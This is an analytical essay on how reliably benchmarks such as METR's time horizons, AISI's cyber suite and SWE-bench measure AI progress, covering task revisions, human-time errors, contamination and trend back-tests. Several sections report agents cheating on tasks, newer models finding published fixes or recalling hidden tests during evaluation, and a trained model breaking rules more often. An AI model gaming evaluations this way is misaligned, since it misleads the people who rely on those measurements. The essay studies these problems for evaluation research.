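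*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus's response to the alarm about this result, argues that the suite had run out of hard enough tasks only at 50% success and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. This was true at 80% for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. But 80% horizons depend even more than 50% horizons on the choice of curve. When METR tried reasonable alternatives to its logistic formula, recent systems' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. The room at 80% is also temporary, and on the UK government's cyber tests there is already none left.

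The error that METR corrected in March 2026 had made the trend slightly too steep, because it shortened the 50% horizons of weak systems and lengthened those of strong ones. Fixing it lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

Adding longer tasks can raise a benchmark's ceiling, but one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least \$8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on work that might require leaving their jobs for weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher expected colleagues to struggle to create new software tasks "from a similar distribution" that could still measure the best agents. METR did add much longer tasks in November 2026, though Kinniment and colleagues still state in the title of their update that capabilities are getting harder to measure. If the longer tasks are also of a different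 kind, they raise the ceiling but change what the horizon measures.

### Replacing tasks and re-testing old systems

When a benchmark's tasks change, evaluators have to rerun old systems on the new tasks. Otherwise a chart compares old systems on one set of tasks with new systems on another. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new time horizons for only 14 of the 33 systems in the first version. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed different software, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew those models.

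The changes for seven of the systems show that the new suite did not multiply every horizon by the same factor. If it had, the slope would have stayed the same and METR could have converted the missing systems' old results.

| System | Horizon in version 1 | Horizon in version 1.1 | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −1.2 |
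| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +0.1 |

Version 1.1 lowered the horizons of the oldest systems and raised those of the newer ones, so METR's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Between the first and last rows, the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which are 32 months apart, version 1 has 5.7 doublings and version 1.1 has 6.5, which shortens the doubling time from 5.6 months to 4.9. About four-fifths of that change comes from GPT-4's lower horizon, so the measured speed of recent progress rose mainly because METR revised its estimate for a system almost three years old.

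The new figure of 131 days is just inside version 1's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. But 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, some of them revised, so one would expect a smaller change.

The long tasks added in the revision also made the estimates of the newest systems' horizons more precise. The upper limit of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Results from a suite that never changes are easier to compare across years, but such a suite soon stops measuring the best systems.

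Leaving out a small share of tasks can change a recent rate. The problems and solutions for about 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left these tasks out, most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Using the lower figure raises the doubling time for the year starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 3.1 months to 3.9.

Almost all of the drop came from the suite's five RE-Bench research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at optimisation problems of this kind. If so, its success on them is real, but an equally reasonable suite with fewer of these problems would have shown slower progress.

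### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as known exactly, though it may rest on a few attempts or an expert's guess. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the November 2026 reanalysis, the confidence intervals for the time horizons widened by 14%.

The results changed more when ErnestScribbler assumed that all the times were wrong in the same direction. If METR's test-takers were unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, systems would reach any given horizon about four months earlier or later than the chart suggests. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changed the doubling time.

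Errors that grow with task length are more dangerous. One such error could arise if stronger programmers did the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test for this.

Progress looks slower than it was if the people timed on long tasks are stronger than those timed on short ones. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks, but the long tasks are recorded as 8 hours because stronger people did them, when the usual test-takers would have needed 16. An AI system can do the one-hour tasks, and a year later its successor can do the long ones. The chart would show the horizon growing from 1 hour to 8, which is three doublings of four months each. If the usual test-takers had done all the tasks, it would show growth from 1 hour to 16, or four doublings of three months each.

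Counting only successful attempts can have the same effect. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* compares two imaginary tasks, one that takes people from 1 to 10 hours and another that takes from 1 to 100. If at least one person finishes each, METR would record about the same time for both, because people who would need 50 hours don't show up among the successes.

The contributor also found that METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. One such mistake hardly affects a trend across many tasks, but it shows how inaccurate the listed time for a single long task can be. That inaccuracy matters for Opus 4.6's horizon, which one task can move by several hours.

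Even random errors can distort the trend among the longest tasks in the suite. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose times came out too high, just as the top scorers in an exam tend to have had some luck. The measured horizon of a system that solves these tasks is then too long.

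To estimate how much errors in the human times inflate the horizons, METR added more random errors, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but hardly changed the horizons of systems before Opus 4.5. With the corrected figure, the doubling time over the year starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be about 3.8 months instead of 3.1.

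METR puts little weight on the exact correction and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%. Random errors therefore probably make recent progress look too fast, while stronger test-takers and missing failures would make it look too slow. Nobody knows which effect is larger. More timings of the longest tasks would reduce the random errors, and records of who attempted which tasks would help measure the effect of stronger test-takers and missing failures.

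*WeirdML Time Horizons* offers a partial check on METR's rate, using a different benchmark. It had language models estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need for a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The resulting horizon doubled about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026, compared with METR's 4.3 months since 2023. The agreement suggests that METR's rate doesn't depend on its particular test-takers, though a language model's estimates could also be worse for longer tasks.

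The AI help available to the people being timed can also change. The WeirdML estimates are for a researcher working without AI, while METR let people use language models on the RE-Bench problems. If benchmark developers time people on new, longer tasks with better AI help than earlier test-takers had, the new times will be too short relative to the old ones, and growth in the horizon will look slower than it is.

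### Budgets, software and cheating

An agent's score depends on the limit set for each attempt, usually a number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows 2.5 million tokens per task on its "narrow cyber suite", in which agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained computer systems. To measure task length, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

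AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* compares two estimates of the doubling time. AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025, and 4.7 months in February 2026 for the period since late 2024. The first rate means nearly threefold growth in a year, and the second nearly sixfold.

AISI uses a fixed limit to keep results comparable, so larger budgets are unlikely to explain the faster rate. Chance might explain part of it, because each estimate is based on few systems, and the older estimate is based on even fewer. But leaving out any single system gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the February result doesn't depend on one unusual model. The February result is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's 80% horizons since o1-preview.

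Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trend lines and reached the limit of what the suite can measure, even at 80% success. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons.

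The token limit keeps the horizon measurable by making the tasks harder for AI, but it probably also lowers the measured rate of progress. In AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated attacks on small company networks, agents get up to 100 million tokens, and recent models benefit most from the larger budgets. If removing the limit would double an older system's horizon and quadruple a newer one's, a chart made with the limit would miss one doubling of progress between them.

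Raising the budget for each new system causes a different problem, because the chart then combines the effects of better models and higher spending. A fixed budget shows how much better models have become at using the same number of tokens, but estimating what a well-funded attacker could do requires results from large budgets. The two methods can give different rates of progress, and both rates can be correct.

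The jump with Mythos Preview also appears outside AISI's suite. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one scale, using a modified version of Epoch's field-specific index. On that scale, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 is two to three months ahead. AISI's six long tasks are therefore not the only reason for the jump, but two systems above the trend are too few to show whether the trend has become steeper.

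AISI also tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed both cyber ranges. On the range that no model had previously solved, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A chart that plots the later version's result at the earlier version's date would make progress look faster than it was.

The software around a model can also affect measured growth. For version 1.1, METR replaced its own testing program, Vivaria, with Inspect. On the old tasks, METR measured GPT-4o's horizon at 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. From GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured horizon therefore doubled 3.7 times with Vivaria and 4.8 times with Inspect.

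Much of that difference is probably due to chance, since the margins of error overlap widely. GPT-4o and o3 did score significantly higher with Vivaria, but on the new tasks, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same horizons with both programs. METR concludes that the new software accounts for only a small part of the change between the two versions of its suite.

Developers of benchmarks must also decide what to do when an agent cheats. METR uses language models and keyword searches, as well as manual checks, to flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to change the scores. Suppose an agent honestly completes 40% of its runs on eight-hour tasks, cheats on 20% and fails the other 40%. If each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.6, its 50% horizon depends on the rule:

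| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 5 hours |
| Leave them out | 8 hours |
| Count them as successes | 13 hours |

The first and last rules give results about 1.4 doublings apart. If all systems cheated equally often and gained equally from it, the choice of rule would mainly affect the measured level of ability, not its rate of growth. If newer agents cheat more, counting cheating runs as successes makes progress look too fast. Excluding those runs can also distort the rate if agents cheat mostly on tasks they can't do honestly, because the remaining runs are then on easier tasks.

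### Which faults change the level and which change the slope

A large fault in a benchmark can leave the measured rate of progress unchanged. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimates that ignoring variation in task difficulty makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long, but calls this "just a level-shift" that changes forecasts by no more than about a year. Some smaller faults distort recent rates more.

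| Fault | Effect on horizons | Effect on the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| All test-takers are too fast or too slow by the same factor | All wrong by the same factor | None |
| The 80% horizon ignores varied difficulty | All too long by a similar factor | Little or none |
| Stronger people do the harder tasks | Newer systems' too short | Too slow |
| Random errors in the longest tasks' human times | Newest systems' too long | Too fast |
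| Systems solve nearly all the longest tasks | Newest systems' almost impossible to locate | Very uncertain in either direction |
| New tasks, but old systems keep their old results | Old and new no longer comparable | Wrong in either direction |
| A fixed token limit that holds back newer systems most | All too short, newest most of all | Too slow |
| Cheating counts as success and becomes more common | Newer systems' too long | Too fast |

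## Does training for the benchmark distort the rate?

When a benchmark stays the same for years, AI developers can train their systems to do well on it. If each new system has had more of this training than the last, performance improves faster on the benchmark than in real use, and the measured doubling time is shorter than the real one.

### How developers can raise a score

Training distorts the rate most crudely when a benchmark's questions and answers leak into the training data. The system can then recall answers instead of working them out, which raises its score without making it better at anything else. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) showed that GPT-2 reached strong leaderboard scores after training on test sets.

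Developers can also raise a score without a leak, by training several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best on the benchmark. Part of that version's lead is luck. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that one model's score on SWE-bench Verified varies by about a point from run to run. If we take one point as the standard deviation, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points too high. A developer that always chooses from ten versions therefore inflates every score equally and doesn't change the measured rate. Versions can also differ in real ability, and choosing by score then favours skill at the kind of task in the benchmark over skills the benchmark doesn't test.

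Reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble the benchmark produces real progress, but in a narrow area. The model tries the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely. If one of four attempts passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Training then reinforces the choices in the successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 and discourages those in each failed attempt with a weight of 0.25. Because no person has to judge the work, a developer can repeat this on thousands of tasks.

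Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, points out in METR's January 2026 note that any task a program can mark can also become a training environment. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes doing this with SWE-bench. The model gets a real bug to fix on a sealed-off computer and earns its reward only if the project's tests pass. METR would need to make its automatically marked tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on if they are not to overstate real-world ability at all, and Kwa expects this to be hard.

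### A one-time gain and a steady gain

Suppose the horizon on actual work doubles every year, and the benchmark horizon starts out equal to it. In one scenario, developers learn to train on benchmark-like tasks in the second year, which gives the benchmark horizon two extra doublings that year and none afterwards. In the other scenario, this training gives it one extra doubling every year from the second year on.

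| End of year | Horizon on actual work | Benchmark horizon, one-time gain | Benchmark horizon, steady gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 | 8 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 64 hours | 128 hours |

With the one-time gain, the measured doubling time drops from 12 months to 4 and then returns to 12. The chart shows progress speeding up and then slowing down, although the rate of progress on actual work never changed. The benchmark horizon stays four times too long, but the measured rate is right again from the third year. A trend measured across all four years would still be too fast, at one doubling every eight months.

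With the steady gain, the doubling time falls to six months and stays there, and the gap doubles every year. Both benchmark horizons are 32 hours after three years, so someone with only that reading couldn't tell which scenario produced it.

Reinforcement learning could follow either pattern. Starting to use it gives a company a boost it can't repeat, but adding more and better training tasks each year may keep producing gains for as long as the company can afford it.

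### What the audits found

Most of the answers to SWE-bench Verified's tasks were online before anyone tested a model on them. In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues found that for about a third of successful solutions on SWE-bench, the problem description or comments contained the answer. In 2025, Liang and colleagues found that models could name the file that needed changing up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for tasks from elsewhere. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites both results.

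OpenAI, which created the Verified version, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. A system that failed those 82 tasks and solved everything else would score about 84%.

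A system can get past such a limit by remembering material from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, but did not estimate how much of the rise came from that exposure.

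Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much models' scores depend on familiarity with the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They disguised the projects by rewording the problems, renaming files and functions, and rearranging and rewriting code without changing what it did. The scores of the four models they tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Disguised code might be harder to work with, so they repeated the experiment on tasks created after the models' release. Success rates on those tasks held up, although the agents needed more steps. Familiarity therefore probably accounts for most of the drop on SWE-bench Verified.

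New tasks may not stay unfamiliar for long. DeepSWE has 113 coding tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its makers wrote from scratch to limit leaks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared results on 89 of them with results on versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without a control like Chen and colleagues' newer tasks, we can't tell how much of each drop occurred because the altered tasks were harder. But Kimi's lead over DeepSeek also shrank, from 8.0 points to 5.5, which extra difficulty alone doesn't obviously explain.

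Leaks also vary widely between developers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) keep writing after answering a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Counting every leaked item as wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek's base model lost only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. Still, a trend line through the best score at each date would show a false jump whenever the lead passed from a developer with clean training data to one whose data included test items.

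### Does the distortion grow with each generation?

All these results compare systems at a single point in time. The best evidence on whether the distortion grows comes from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain tested three successive Claude models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of code repairs in several programming languages, first under standard conditions and then under strict ones that removed the project's history and blocked nearly all internet access.

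| Model, at maximum effort | Standard score | Strict score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

Over the three models, the score rose by 14.8 points under standard conditions and by 6.0 under strict ones. In log-odds, the standard score rose about three times as fast as the strict score. The newer models often found the published fix during the test instead of writing their own. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, Jain's automated audit attributed 63% of Opus 4.8's successes to finding the fix this way.

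The difference didn't grow for OpenAI's models. At a similar setting, it fell from 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 to 3.4 for GPT-5.5. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a competing coding model, but that model's score fell even more than Opus 4.8's on SWE-bench Pro. Blocking the internet may also take away legitimate help, though Opus 4.6 scored almost as well without it.

These models looked answers up, so the table doesn't show that the answers were in their training data. Reinforcement learning could still encourage models to look answers up, since it rewards whatever passes the tests. METR reviews suspicious runs, so this behavior should distort its time horizons less than it distorts a benchmark that counts every pass.

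Memorisation also appears to be growing. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, checks their work with hidden tests. In a task to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test would check, although the instructions gave no ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found possible cases of such recall in 9 of 63 tasks while Kimi K3.1 Pro was working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

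*FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark based on 180 research papers about optimisation, asked models to describe each paper's method from its title alone. Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of knowing 25 of the papers, and Claude Fable 5 showed signs of knowing 103. Knowing the literature is partly real ability, since a human expert would know it too. Removing every paper that any model seemed to know left the same models in the lead, but the measured rate of progress could still have changed.

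### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

If training on benchmark-like tasks improved all other work equally, it wouldn't widen the gap. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, offer some evidence that the gains spread. They trained an open NVIDIA model on expert-written coding tasks, excluding tasks from any project that also appeared in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro or DeepSWE. Its score rose from 86.9% to 92.1% on a revised version of SWE-bench Pro and from 63.9% to 70.3% on Terminal-Bench. Because of the exclusions, leaks from the new training tasks are unlikely to explain the first gain.

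The gains didn't carry over to SWE-bench Verified, where the score went from 73.3% to 72.8%. When the model used different software from the kind it had trained with, its improvement on Terminal-Bench shrank to 1.6 points, which could be chance. Part of what it had learned was apparently how to use one particular set of tools.

Mehta and Chen trained another version of the model only to answer questions about PDF documents, and it gained 8.0 points on simulated office tasks with unfamiliar tools. The skill carried over to very different work, but this version also broke the rules in 40.0% of the tasks, up from 34.7%. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

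Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found gains that carried over much less widely. They trained a small model on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it hadn't seen, but not on a related test of detective puzzles. The model scored close to chance on those puzzles, so a small improvement might not have shown up.

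Reworded questions are also hard to keep out of training data. In the training data of an open model, Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of 76% of the problems in one programming benchmark and all of those in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. When they mixed reworded questions into training data at a rate they considered realistic, about 4 items in 10,000, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. A model's score can therefore rise even on benchmark questions that never leaked, without the model improving much on other tasks.

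### When two metrics share the same error

METR's time horizon and the ECI both show progress speeding up in 2024. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems if both depend on the kind of task that developers had just begun to train for. Suppose progress in coding goes from 10 points a year to 20, while progress in everything else stays at 10. A metric that is 70% coding will rise by 17 points a year, and one that is 80% coding will rise by 18. The two metrics agree closely, but performance on a job that is 20% coding improves by 12 points a year.

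Some critics think something like this happened when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Many new benchmarks arrived with them in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where those models are strongest, and became part of the ECI. At about the same time, the best systems on METR's suite were moving from the few-second tasks to the longer HCAST tasks. The critics suspect that in both cases the later tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, which would make steady progress look faster. They accept that the evidence is far from conclusive.

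The agreement between METR's metric and Epoch AI's ECI rules out errors that affect only one of them. Epoch AI doesn't use METR's human times to calculate the ECI, so mistakes in those times can't explain why the ECI sped up. To rule out a shared error, a third metric would need to use tasks that developers weren't training for, such as work that no program can grade.

### Safeguards and their costs

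Keeping tasks private lets evaluators reuse them, but outsiders can't check them, and developers can sometimes still see them. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it was slow to explain who owned its mathematics problems and who could see them. OpenAI had access to many of them under a verbal agreement not to train on them.

Keeping a benchmark private also doesn't prevent training on similar tasks. The unseen half of MuSR was in effect a private test, and scores on it still rose. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturated about as much as public ones of similar age, though their comparison included only four private ones.

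New tasks in each period give leaks less time to spread. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a private benchmark whose makers build new editions from six months of recent research papers, using the same procedure each time. One edition can still be harder than another. Suppose a system scores 60% on the spring questions and 55% on the autumn ones, and its successor scores 70% on the autumn ones. Comparing each system's first result gives a gain of 10 points, but the gain on the autumn questions is 15. A fair comparison therefore requires rerunning the old systems on the new tasks, as with METR's revised suite.

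Choosing new tasks because current systems fail them creates a different error. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses original tasks written by experts, which keeps the solutions off the internet, but it selects tasks that current leading models find difficult. If a system has an even chance on each of 200 tasks and tries each one once, it will fail about 100. If the test-makers keep only those, its score on them is 0%. An equally able successor would score about 50%, so the chart would show a gain of about 50 percentage points with no improvement in ability.

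Evaluators can also repair an old benchmark, but this breaks the trend in its scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks after 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing them. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the new version. The rise from 80.3% to 99.4% can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, because it combines the effects of better systems and fairer tasks. The repaired benchmark also has almost no room left to measure further improvement.

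Human grading can catch work that passes the tests without doing the job, but it costs more and the graders' standards may drift. Developers may also become able to train models on the tasks that humans now grade. In four of Mehta and Chen's five training runs, a language model graded the responses against experts' criteria or answers, so developers can already train on some work that once needed a human grader.

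## Can these metrics predict, and can they show that progress is speeding up?

Training on similar tasks, running out of hard tasks and changing the test conditions can all distort a measured trend. Forecasters can check how much this matters with a back-test, which extends an old trend and compares it with what happened next.

### Back-testing the seven-month trend

In March 2025, the best system in the paper by Kwa and colleagues was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. If the horizon doubled every seven months, a year later it would be

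$$50 \times 2^{12/7} \approx 164\text{ minutes},$$

or 2.7 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On the seven-month trend, no system would have reached 12 hours until about May 2027, so the forecast was 15 months late.

That 12-hour figure is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5 hours, is above the forecast. The forecast's own margin of error doesn't account for the miss either. The 95% interval for the original doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives forecasts of 2.4 to 3.8 hours. That interval includes only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and runs, not the possibility that the trend would later change.

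Kwa and colleagues had also noticed that the horizon might have been doubling every four months since 2024. A forecast based on that shorter, noisier stretch of data would have been much more accurate.

| Forecast from 50 minutes in February 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 2.7 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 6.7 hours | 22 hours |
| Measured | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

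The last figure, for GPT-6 Astra, comes from METR's November 2026 suite, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, the seven-month forecast is too low by a factor of about seven, which is more than any known change of suite would explain.

In March 2025, the recent trend was not obviously the right one to use. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the early estimate of faster growth rested on six data points. Forecasters always have to choose between a long period, which may hide an important change, and a short one, which may be mostly noise. The same post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power and companies could no longer increase it so fast. METR's November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which shows no clear sign of a slowdown yet, but the forecast also covers 2027.

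### Back-testing the ECI

Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on their capability scale. They fitted a straight line to the best systems released before September 2024 and extended it over the following year, and it came out slightly too low. They had deliberately picked a hard starting date, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and every system that set a new record in the following months was a reasoning model. The line was fitted to data that included no reasoning models, so a small miss is about as good as one could expect.

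The forecast from late 2025 was a rise of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the public scale. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At the forecast rate, the score eleven months later would be about 162, and Claude Fable 5 scored 161. The forecast seems to have been accurate over that period, but this is a rough check because it uses only two systems and another system may have scored higher by then.

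The ECI probably did better than METR's seven-month trend because its data began later. Most of METR's chart up to 2025 covered the slower years, while the ECI's average covered 2023 to late 2025, so the faster growth since 2024 had more weight in it. The ECI's success provides little evidence about progress in actual work.

### The S-curve hypothesis

An exponential curve and the first half of an S-shaped curve look almost the same, so someone who sees only that half can't tell from its shape whether growth will continue or level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported levelling off about as well as they supported exponential growth.

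They used the horizons of 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2),$$

where $h$ is the horizon, $d$ the release date, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\gamma$ the ceiling. The inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, came out at 6 June 2025. METR had tried such a curve as well, but its inflection point had been far in the future.

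The simple S-curve was wrong within months. A logistic curve is at half its final height at its inflection point. The fitted curve's inflection point was in June 2025, when the best horizons were around two hours, so it must level off at around four. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems, had already passed that with 4 hours and 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16.

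Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from training it to reason. Each follows its own S-curve:

$$h = \gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\,r(d)\big).$$

Here $b$ is base ability and $r$ is reasoning ability, which counts only for systems trained to reason. In the fit, base ability has its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning ability in June 2026. Growth looks exponential for a while because gains in reasoning replace gains in base ability as base ability levels off, but growth ends when reasoning levels off too, unless somebody makes another breakthrough.

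They also proved a general result about the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. With three curves, all of them grow exponentially at first, and the product grows at the sum of their rates. After the first inflection point only two are still growing quickly, then one, then none, so the product's line on a logarithmic chart becomes less steep at each stage. A fixed set of technologies should therefore produce a line that bends downwards. The line can bend upwards only if a new technology is added or an old one starts to improve faster.

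This model's forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Later measurements are evidence against it. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 50 minutes, it would have been about four hours in July 2026. METR had already measured at least 16 hours in May, so both forecasts were probably too low even before they diverged. The horizon kept growing after July and reached about a working week by September. However, the model may have predicted the plateau only a year or two too early, and no measurement up to 2026 can rule out a plateau in 2028.

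The quality of fit was never strong evidence for the S-curve. The simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured both errors in raw time. They had fitted the S-curve to minimise error in raw time, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 20% is 48 seconds on a four-minute horizon and 36 minutes on a three-hour one, so in raw time the comparison depends almost entirely on the few newest systems. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested each curve on the same data they had used to fit it. They offered the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not as a forecast to rely on, and asked for the two curves to be tested against later data. So far the later data favour the exponential, or something faster.

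### How to test for a speed-up

To test for acceleration, researchers compare a single straight line with one that is allowed to change slope at a break date $s$:

$$y(t) = \begin{cases} a + b_1 t & \text{if } t \le s,\\ a + b_1 s + b_2(t - s) & \text{if } t > s.\end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is either a score on a scale such as the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon. The slope ratio is $b_2/b_1$. If the ECI rises by 8 points a year before the break and 16 after it, the ratio is 2.

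Since the broken line will always fit the existing data at least as well as the straight one, Epoch AI compared its candidate curves by cross-validation, as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's formula. In its April 2026 analysis, it fitted each curve to the earliest systems, recorded the errors on later releases, then added one more system to the fitting data and repeated the process. It chose in advance to compare errors over the six months following the fitting data. The eight candidates were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one break, a slightly accelerating line, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

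Epoch AI applied the method to the ECI, METR's horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. The single straight line performed best only on WeirdML. On the other three, the pair of lines performed best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

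The exception has two possible explanations. AI may really have improved at a constant rate on WeirdML, because the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training for those conditions. Or the WeirdML index, with only about a year of data from before reasoning models, may have too little data to show a change in slope.

Several of the accelerating curves also predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the data could show that a single straight line was wrong but not which of the others was right. The choice matters a great deal for forecasts, because a pair of lines means that progress sped up once and has been steady since, while an exponential or a hyperbola means that it is still speeding up.

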